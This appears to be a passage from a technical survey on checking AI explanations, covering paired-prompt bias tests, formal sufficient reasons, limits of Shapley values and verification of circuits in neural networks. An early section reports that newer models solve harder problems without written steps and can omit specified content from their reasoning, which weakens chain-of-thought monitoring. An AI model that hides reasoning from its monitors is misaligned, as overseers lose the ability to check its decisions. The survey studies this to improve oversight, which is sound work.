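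The figures for the 919 vignettes show how large this error can be. Arcuschin and colleagues' rule classifies a bias as unverbalized only if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the flipped cases. In the larger model, swapping gender changes 7.4% of answers and paraphrasing changes 6.0%. If gender causes only the difference, and a model's reasoning mentions gender in exactly the cases where gender changed the answer, those mentions would appear in 1.4/7.4 = 19% of the flipped cases. The rule would then wrongly classify the bias as unverbalized. An auditor can allow for this by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to a second copy of each prompt, and comparing the mentions only with the flips in excess of those the irrelevant sentence causes.

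Other tests alter the model's written reasoning. The auditor cuts it short or inserts a mistake, then checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

Such independence is becoming more common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. One measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability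 to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the ability is likely to keep growing.

When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written steps, those steps must contain at least part of the reasoning that produced the answer. This is now true of fewer problems, and it was probably never true of simple decisions such as whether to interview an applicant. A model that doesn't need its written reasoning can use a hint, or an applicant's race, without mentioning it. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although its tests don't show how often they do so unprompted. Reasoning that mentions every hint in a test is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it was for earlier models. Paired-prompt tests that compare only the final decisions avoid this problem because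 they don't rely on the model's written reasoning.

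## Checking explanations of single decisions

A model's written reasoning is hard to check, partly because it rarely contains an exact claim. An explanation that lists input features can contain an exact claim about what happens to the decision when those features stay fixed and the others change. A verifier can test this claim by running the model on altered inputs, or prove it from the model's weights.

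### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let f be the model, x the input it decided on and S a set of features. For any other input z, write (x_S; z_rest) for the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. S is a sufficient reason for the decision if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every permitted z.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the decision while the others stay as they are:

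f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for at least one permitted z.

The applicant whom the hiring program rejected had three years of experience and a degree from a college ranked 30th. Experience is a contrastive reason, because more than five years would have led to an offer. College is another contrastive reason, and the only sufficient reason is the two features together. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason, because if it left out all the features in one, changing them could still change the decision. Rejected applicants usually want a contrastive reason so they can see what would have had to be different.

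A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to keep the decision unchanged with probability t or more, when z comes from the population model:

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ t.

The full list of features is always a sufficient reason, so an explanation is only useful if it is short. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and cardinally minimal if no smaller set of any features is sufficient. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns over $80,000, and anyone who has both a guarantor and a clean credit record. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the guarantor and the clean record together are a subset-minimal reason, because neither is enough alone. They are not a cardinally minimal reason, because income alone is sufficient.

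### Why adding a feature can weaken an explanation

Suppose a model decides by majority vote among three features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1, 0), the decision is 1. The table shows the probability that the decision stays the same when some features are fixed, first for this input and then averaged over all eight inputs.

| Features fixed | For the input (1, 1, 0) | Average over all inputs |
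|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| First and third | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First and second | 1 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If the first feature is fixed at 1, the decision stays the same unless the other two are both 0, so the probability of keeping the decision is 0.75. If the third feature is also fixed at 0, the decision stays the same only when the second is 1, and the probability falls to 0.5.

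A strict sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, because fixing more features leaves fewer possible variations. A greedy search therefore works for strict reasons. It removes a feature whenever the remaining set is still sufficient, and stops when it can't remove any single feature. With probabilistic reasons, adding a feature can lower the probability of the same decision, so the search can stop too early. Suppose a fraud filter clears a payment if the card and the phone are both foreign or both domestic, and 30% of cards and 30% of phones are foreign, independently. For a payment where both are foreign, fixing both features guarantees that the filter clears it. Fixing only one gives a 30% chance, and fixing neither gives 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. At a threshold of 50%, the search stops with two features because it can't remove either one, although the empty set would pass.

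The averages in the right-hand column never fall when another feature is fixed. Among inputs that share the fixed values, let p be the proportion that get decision 1. Two random inputs from this group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing one more feature splits the group into subgroups. Because this probability is a convex function of p, its average over the subgroups is at least as high as its value for the whole group.

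### How hard it is to find a short reason

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this difference has large computational consequences. They call an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns the model's decisions on average. Earlier work showed that finding a subset-minimal local probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees with independent features, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every tree and input, though it may still be easy for many trees.

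Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a decision tree with independent features, the greedy search finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time. The same holds for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset is used in place of the population. Even with a fixed dataset, the local problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

Global and local reasons differ more when the goal is a cardinally minimal reason. If the features are also independent in the dataset, a greedy search finds a global contrastive reason that is larger than the smallest possible one by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of cases. For global sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how strongly the features interact. For local reasons, unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a reason within any fixed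 multiple of the smallest size, even if the dataset contains a single case. Independence is a strong condition, since age and experience, for example, are correlated in real records.

Global reasons also can't replace local ones. An auditor can use a global reason to learn which features generally determine a model's decisions, but a rejected applicant needs to know about one decision. The hardness results apply to finding a short reason, but checking a proposed one is much easier if the verifier can accept some probability of error.

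### Checking a reason by sampling

The verifier fixes the features in the proposed reason, draws the others from the population model, runs the decision model on each draw and counts how often the decision stays the same. To estimate this rate to within 2 percentage points with 99% confidence, the verifier needs 6,623 draws by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 790 by the normal approximation if the rate is close to 95%. These draws take little compute if the verifier can query the same model that made the decision.

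Two mistakes can invalidate the result. If the verifier draws each feature separately, some draws will describe impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience, and the model's decisions about them will count towards the rate. If the verifier tries many sets on the same draws and keeps the one with the highest rate, that rate will tend to be too high, so the verifier needs to estimate it again on a fresh sample.

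Anchors, a widely used method from 2018, searches for explanations by sampling, adding features until the estimated rate reaches a threshold. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that this gives no guarantee about the explanation's size, and that including every feature always reaches the threshold.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, used a solver to check whether Anchors' explanations for image classifiers were strictly sufficient. The explanations passed in 25% of cases for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photographs. Anchors may still have met its own probabilistic standard, because an explanation that keeps the decision in 99.9% of variations is excellent by that standard but fails the strict one. The strict standard is more appropriate when an attacker might choose the variation.

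Sampling can also check whether an explanation is stable. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives the example of a photograph that a network classifies as a loggerhead turtle. The explanation consists of a few patches of the image, and the network still classifies the image as a turtle when only those patches are visible. Revealing three more patches changes the classification to "coral reef". The paper calls an explanation hard-stable at radius r if revealing up to r extra features never changes the classification. Soft stability is the proportion of such additions that leave it unchanged.

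Checking hard stability by brute force soon becomes impractical. With 75 hidden patches and a radius of 10, there are nearly a trillion possible additions. An earlier method proves hard stability for a smoothed model, which averages the network's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the image. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which is usually less accurate than the original, while sampling works on the original model at any radius.

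The paper also offers a sampling certificate for hard stability, which requires every draw to leave the answer unchanged. The certificate shows only that harmful additions are rare. It does not establish hard stability, because a single harmful addition is enough to break it. In the example with 75 patches, the soft rate is a poor guide to what happens when one or two patches are added, because about 85% of the possible additions reveal exactly ten.

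### Checking a reason by proof

A solver that can prove an explanation sufficient can also help to build one. The procedure starts with every feature fixed and tries freeing them one at a time. If the solver proves that the decision can't change, the feature stays free. If the solver finds a change, the feature is fixed again. One pass through the features produces a subset-minimal explanation, because a feature that was needed when more of the others were fixed is still needed when fewer are. The result depends on the order in which features are tried, and another order might give a much shorter explanation.

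For images, these methods usually let each free pixel change only slightly. An explanation then shows that small changes to those pixels can't alter the decision, which is a weaker claim than one about all possible changes.

Explaining the classification of a 784-pixel image can take up to 784 solver calls, each of which can take exponential time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the time by merging similar neurons into a smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. Any explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. In the paper's example, a network with three inputs scores class 2 higher than class 1 for the input (0, 1, 1), and the method checks whether fixing the third input alone guarantees this result. With three neurons merged into one, the score for class 1 lies between 4 and 28 and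 the score for class 2 between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the third input is sufficient. With only two neurons merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, so class 2 always scores higher and the third input is sufficient. The method starts with heavy merging and splits neurons only when the result is inconclusive. This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

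When a solver runs out of time on a feature, as often happens with larger networks, the standard procedure keeps that feature in the explanation. The explanation remains sufficient but may include many irrelevant features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) labels the undecided features "unknown" and lets them vary in later searches, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the decision. The explanation then has two levels, one for features where the solver found such a change and one for features it couldn't decide. The paper's tool, FaVeX, also starts each search from the input that came closest to changing the decision in the previous search.

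*FAME* frees many features at once. Two features may each be harmless alone but change the decision together, so testing them separately isn't enough. FAME calculates how much each feature could reduce the winning class's lead over each rival, and frees a group only if these reductions add up to no more than the lead. If the lead is 1.0 and four pixels could reduce it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, FAME can free the first three, which total 0.9, but not all four. An exact solver can then try to shorten the explanation further.

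The next table gives average results, with the comparison results in brackets. Neuron merging is compared with the standard procedure under the same time limit. FaVeX is compared with an earlier search method on the two small networks and with the standard treatment of timeouts on the two large ones. FAME, which includes the final exact step here, is compared with an earlier tool, VeriX+.

| Method and network | Images | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
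|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron merging | Digits | 204 (409) | Limit of 100 seconds |
| Neuron merging | Traffic signs | 231 (502) | Limit of 10,000 seconds |
| FaVeX, 20 hidden neurons | Digits | 71 (71) | 21 seconds (65) |
| FaVeX, 100 hidden neurons | Digits | 83 (83) | 48 seconds (146) |
| FaVeX, 24,600 hidden neurons | Digits | 255 (248) | 10 minutes (45) |
| FaVeX, 230,000 hidden neurons | Digits | 457 (452) | 74 minutes (239) |
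| FAME, fully connected | Digits | 224 (280) | 14 seconds (14) |
| FAME, convolutional | Digits | 114 (160) | 34 seconds (57) |
| FAME, fully connected | Traffic signs | 333 (313) | 9 seconds (56) |
| FAME, convolutional | Traffic signs | 322 (338) | 138 seconds (185) |

The papers used different networks, computers and limits on how far each pixel could change, so only the comparisons in brackets are fair. FAME's explanations were shorter than VeriX+'s in three of the four cases, but longer for the fully connected traffic-sign network. The figures for the largest FaVeX network come from only three images.

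The larger problem is that explanations can be too long to be useful. A list of 457 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a digit is of little use to a person, even with a proof. FaVeX's two levels help somewhat, because the solver found decision-changing variations for only 207 of those pixels. Both of its large networks had also been trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, and they are far smaller than a modern language model.

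### What an accurate attribution score leaves open

Many explanations give each feature a score instead of listing a few features. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. The expected output starts at the model's average over the population and changes as the features of x are revealed one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

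For the majority vote at (1, 1, 0), the first two features score 1/3 each and the third scores −1/6. The scores add up to 1/2, which is the difference between the decision (1) and the average decision (1/2).

With independent features, a verifier can estimate these values by sampling. Each draw picks a random order and random values for the features not yet revealed, and compares the model's decisions just before and just after revealing the feature. The difference lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as for a single decision, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many draws. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 2,952 draws per feature. For some networks, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, calculate guaranteed bounds on the exact values, and suggest using them to test the accuracy of faster estimates.

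Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to a subset-minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In the majority vote, the only such reason consists of the first two features, so the third is irrelevant but still gets a score of −1/6. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any number of features, there are yes-or-no models in which irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones.

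The ranking can also go wrong in the majority vote if some values are more common than others. Suppose the first and third features are each 1 for 90% of people, and the second is 1 for 50%. At (1, 1, 0), the first feature now scores 0.06, the second 0.28 and the third −0.24. The third feature's score is four times the size of the first's, but changing the third feature could not alter the decision while the first two stay fixed.

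Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what the user wants to know. The third feature counted against this person because most people have a 1 there, which usually helps them. A score of −0.24 is a reasonable measure of that, but it is misleading when someone takes it as evidence that the decision depended on the feature.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores can also fail to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

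For example, suppose a lending model adds up separate functions of income and other features. The two properties force the score for income to equal the income function's value for the applicant minus its average over the population. If the income functions in two such models both equal 0.6 for the applicant and average 0.4, both models give income a score of +0.2. But just above the applicant's income, one function might rise and the other fall, with differences elsewhere that keep the averages equal. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would help.

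Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. The guarantee has to cover every model in the class, so the scores may still be informative about a particular model, as they are for a linear one. But in their experiments with eight datasets, the scores were also unreliable on average. They cite researchers who analyzed clinical trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion doesn't follow, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

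They recommend specifying the question and querying the model directly. For example, one can test whether a higher income would help by running the model with a higher income, and whether a watermark affects the diagnosis from an X-ray by running the model with and without the watermark.

When two features carry almost the same information, such as age and years of experience, training can produce equally accurate models, some relying mainly on age and others on experience. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, be the same for all of them, and rank every pair of features. A faithful ranking must put age first for some models and experience first for others. The result still allows a faithful ranking for one fixed model, but that ranking may reverse when the developer retrains the model.

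### The argument for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, instead of complex models explained afterwards. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also argued that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones on structured data such as criminal records.

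The first argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A sufficient reason describes only one decision, and it can be entirely correct. The argument from accuracy is weaker for images and text, where simple models are rarely as accurate as neural networks. The hardness results for decision trees also show that a model that looks easy to understand can still be hard to explain correctly.

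Neural additive models, a compromise between the two, offer evidence on both sides. Such a model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

A neural additive model applies a separate function to each input feature and adds up the results. The decision is "yes" if the total is at least zero. People usually interpret these models by plotting each function at sampled points. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations based on 1,000 evenly spaced points per check. On two credit datasets, only 31% and 25% of them passed verification. The sampled points can miss a narrow dip in one function, and a minimal explanation leaves little room for such errors.

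The same structure makes proofs much easier. Freeing a feature can lower the total by at most the difference between its function's current value and its lowest permitted value. For a "yes" decision, a set of features is safe to free exactly when these reductions add up to no more than the current total. FAME uses the same kind of sum, but only as a cautious bound. To free as many features as possible, the verifier frees those with the smallest reductions first. Any other set of the same size has a total reduction at least as large, so no other choice can free more features, and the remaining explanation is cardinally minimal.

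A solver only has to bound each small network closely enough to rank the features. A binary search then finds how many features the verifier can free. On breast cancer data, this gave explanations with 4.0 features on average in 36 seconds. The standard procedure, which guarantees only subset-minimality, gave about 16 features and took over 10 minutes. On one of the credit datasets, the new method took 318 seconds and the standard one 146, but the new method's explanations had 5.6 features instead of 15.6.

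The tradeoff is that no feature's effect in these models can depend on another feature. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of features makes finding a smallest sufficient reason as hard as it is for neural networks in general. Under standard assumptions, even a solver that could instantly check any proposed reason would sometimes need exponentially many checks.

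Efficient methods are still available in two cases. In the first, the interacting features form small separate groups, so the model is a sum of parts that share no features. For every choice of free features within a group, the verifier calculates how far that group's part could fall. In the second, the verifier searches for explanations that meet a stricter condition, under which a free feature may take different values in different parts of the sum. Suppose a feature appears in two parts, which contribute −2 and 3 if it is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The total is always 1, so it is safe to free the feature. Under the stricter condition, however, both parts could contribute −2, for a total of −4, so the feature stays in the explanation. Every explanation that meets the stricter condition is sufficient, but it may be longer than necessary.

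Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets, letting free features change by at most 0.1. The method with separate groups gave shorter explanations on average than two standard searches on all nine datasets, and it was faster than both on seven. On the German credit data, its explanations used 31% of the features, compared with 55% and 66% for the standard searches. The stricter condition gave the shortest explanations on only four datasets.

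Interactions also improved accuracy. For predictions of bicycle rentals, accuracy rose from 91.6% when features could interact in pairs to 93.0% when up to four could. The method found a proven smallest explanation in every case with interactions of up to three features, but not with four, where the groups grew larger and the search became much harder.

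## Checking circuits inside a neural network

An explanation that lists input features can show what a decision depends on, but not how the network computes it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to describe that computation. The result is usually a circuit, a part of the network said to produce a given behaviour.

### What a circuit claim says

Researchers treat the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's information separately. The edges carry the output of one node to the input of another. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the network's input to its output. One standard graph of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model often used in this research, has 32,491 edges. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that a small share of these edges is enough to perform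 a particular task. In indirect object identification, for example, the model should complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to" with "Anna".

To test whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour, a verifier replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour persists. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activity that a corrupted prompt produces. For example, if a prompt says that a war lasted from 1973 to "19", the model should complete the second date with a later year. The corrupted prompt might change 1973 to 1901, so that almost any completion would fit. The choice of replacement matters because some replacements, such as zero, may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

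*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's. If the answers differ on 12 of 100 prompts, the circuit error is 12%. Circuit error measures agreement with the network rather than correctness, so a faithful circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

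### Hypothesis tests for a given circuit

A circuit with low error may still contain unnecessary edges, and the rest of the network may be able to do the task without it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests that also check for these problems. Each test uses a task score, such as how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Tom".

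| Test | Null hypothesis | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on between 40% and 60% of inputs | Not rejected |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the remainder's scores are unrelated to the full network's | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a randomly added one, in over 90% of comparisons | Not rejected for any edge |
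| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of comparisons | Rejected |

In the tests of equivalence, independence and minimality, the null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against this. A small sample makes passing easier, as it does for a model that an auditor presumes fair. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence or independence test. The equivalence test also ignores how much the circuit's scores differ from the network's. A circuit that scores far above the network on half the inputs and far below it on the other half would pass.

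Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built by hand to contain them, and these passed all three ideal tests. The other four came from trained networks. A circuit that continues repeated patterns passed the independence and minimality tests, and one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, one that identifies indirect objects and one that predicts later years, failed all three. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% in the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

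These two circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. The removal tests were harder to interpret. Removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire network when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zero. Damage from removal is therefore weak evidence unless it appears under several kinds of replacement.

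### Different data, different circuits

These tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found. Méloux and colleagues examined whether a different sample of prompts would have led to the same circuit. Most discovery methods score each edge by how much replacing it changes the answer, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Exact scores require separate runs for every edge and prompt, so researchers usually approximate them. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was about half the mean. With a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

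To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues use the Jaccard index:

overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them).

Méloux and colleagues tested circuit discovery on three tasks in GPT-2 Small and in two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. For each combination of task and model, they made 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and repeated the discovery on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the pair, so two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25 = 0.6. The mean overlap was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The circuits also disagreed with the full network on 44% of inputs on average, and they varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

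Overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased ones (0.799) than with bootstrap resamples (0.561). The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, so its gap from the newly generated prompts is surprising. Part of the instability may come from the resampling itself.

Changing the settings of the discovery method could have a larger effect. In one Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with the median circuit for each task. For the later-year task, the median circuit had 28 edges and another had 10. They shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet their circuit errors were almost the same, at 19% and 20%. For indirect objects, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of six and nine edges. These are the extremes, and for subject–verb agreement the overlap never fell below 0.53.

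Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

Instability can result from too little data or from crude approximations, and better methods could then reduce it. Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which several circuits fit equally well however much data there is. A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, can illustrate it. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

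- v₁ equals x₂;
- v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁;
- v₄ and v₅ both equal 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise;
- v₆ is always 0.

The output is the XOR of the components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two matching pairs cancel, so the output is always x₂. The circuit {v₁} reproduces this exactly, and so does {v₂, v₄}, which shares no components with it, so testing more inputs could not show which is the real circuit. A discovery method that always returned {v₁} would be perfectly stable, but the ambiguity would remain. Low instability therefore doesn't rule out non-identifiability, and high instability is consistent with it but doesn't prove it.

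### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee stability against a limited number of changes to the data. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Start with a set of examples of one concept, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles.
2. Delete each example at random with probability p, and run the discovery method on the rest. With p = 0.6, about 20 photographs remain.
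3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears in the resulting circuit.
4. Include a component if its inclusion rate is above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its exclusion rate is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

Each rate must exceed τ by a margin that allows for sampling error and includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of components. The overall error probability is 0.1%.

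The certified radius r is the number of examples that someone could add, remove or replace without reversing a decision. To derive it for replacements, suppose that two datasets differ in r examples, and apply the same random deletions to both. With probability pʳ, all r of those examples are deleted. What remains is then identical, and so is the circuit. The inclusion rates for the two datasets can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ. A component with a rate above τ keeps its majority as long as

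τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, or pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Taking logarithms, and remembering that log p is negative, gives

r = the whole part of log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, this is log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so the certificate covers four edits. After four edits, an inclusion rate of 90% could fall to 90 − 34.4 = 55.6%, still a majority. After five, it could fall to 49%.

This argument shows only that the majority stays on the same side. Anani and colleagues state that certified decisions remain unchanged, but a rate that falls from above 90% to 56% is below the threshold, so the procedure would abstain and drop the component from the circuit. The proof does rule out a component moving from certified inclusion to certified exclusion, or the reverse.

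Increasing p raises the radius but leaves less data for each run. In the main experiments on photographs, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 give a radius of only 1. The language experiments reach a radius of 59 by deleting 99% of the 100 prompts, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

The certified circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and at least as accurate. For a network that classifies photographs, Anani and colleagues found one circuit for each of 100 classes and measured how often it classified images of that class correctly. The certified circuits were right 95% of the time and used 34% of the network's channels, while the uncertified ones were right 83% of the time and used 70%. In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of uncertified ones on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. Across repeated runs with different random seeds, the mean overlap between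 circuits was 0.973. For the photographs, storing intermediate results meant that 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as much computation as one.

However, an accurate circuit may not be faithful to the full network. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%. Their answers must therefore differ on at least 87% of those images, which is a very high circuit error. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

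The components the procedure leaves out can be the ones an auditor most needs to know about. For digital watches, many of the omitted components responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues treat leaving them out as removing spurious cues. But if the network does use wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without those components makes the network's method look sounder than it is.

Stability alone does not show whether the circuit is right, because a discovery method that always returned the same components, regardless of the network, would pass every stability test.

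### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Hadad and colleagues use a solver to prove that a circuit agrees with its network. They join the network and a copy of it into one larger network, give both the same input, and fix activity outside the circuit at zero in the copy. As in solver-based proofs of individual fairness, the solver then looks for a counterexample, here an input within a chosen region on which the two disagree by more than a tolerance.

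To find a circuit, the method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the solver can prove that the smaller circuit still agrees with the whole network. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs, then had the solver check the circuits that sampling found. The table gives averages, leaving out the few cases where the solver ran out of time on that check.

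| Images | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

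The proved circuits were only slightly larger, so the guarantee costs mainly time. Sampling took less than a second per circuit.

Each proof covers only slight changes to the pixels of three images. For the three classification tasks, the tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class, so a circuit could stay within it and still choose a different class. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep the highest score on the digits, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. The proofs also cover only tiny networks. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the Llama models that Méloux and colleagues tested.

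Setting the activity outside the circuit to zero is an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues also prove a version in which that activity can take any values that inputs from a region would produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing outside activity with zeros or averages met this condition.

They also distinguish four grades of minimality, and the two strictest match those for feature explanations. The toy XOR network has an example of each grade.

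| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components works | {v₁} |

In the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing both leaves a working circuit, and the original is therefore only locally minimal. Hadad and colleagues give the first five components as their example of the weakest grade of minimality, but removing any one of those components changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too.

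A stricter grade generally takes more solver calls. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the network's size for quasi-minimality, and can grow with the square of that size for local minimality. Adding v₂ to the working circuit {v₁} breaks it, so a greedy search can stop too early, as it can for probabilistic sufficient reasons. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to tolerate every outside activity from a region at least as large as the input region, and activities from different inputs can be combined freely. One greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. Free combination is a strong condition, because components that respond to the same input usually vary together.

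### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Another way to judge an explanation is by how much it helps to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Running such a network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, proves its accuracy, but this brute-force method is impractical for larger networks. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

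In this explanation, the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used parts of the explanation to build 102 kinds of proof, each giving a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. The table shows averages for four of them. "Cubic" means the computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

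| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic, using part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, using more of it | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on the result that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the others. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. Where the explanation doesn't determine a value, a proof has to assume the one that would harm accuracy most.

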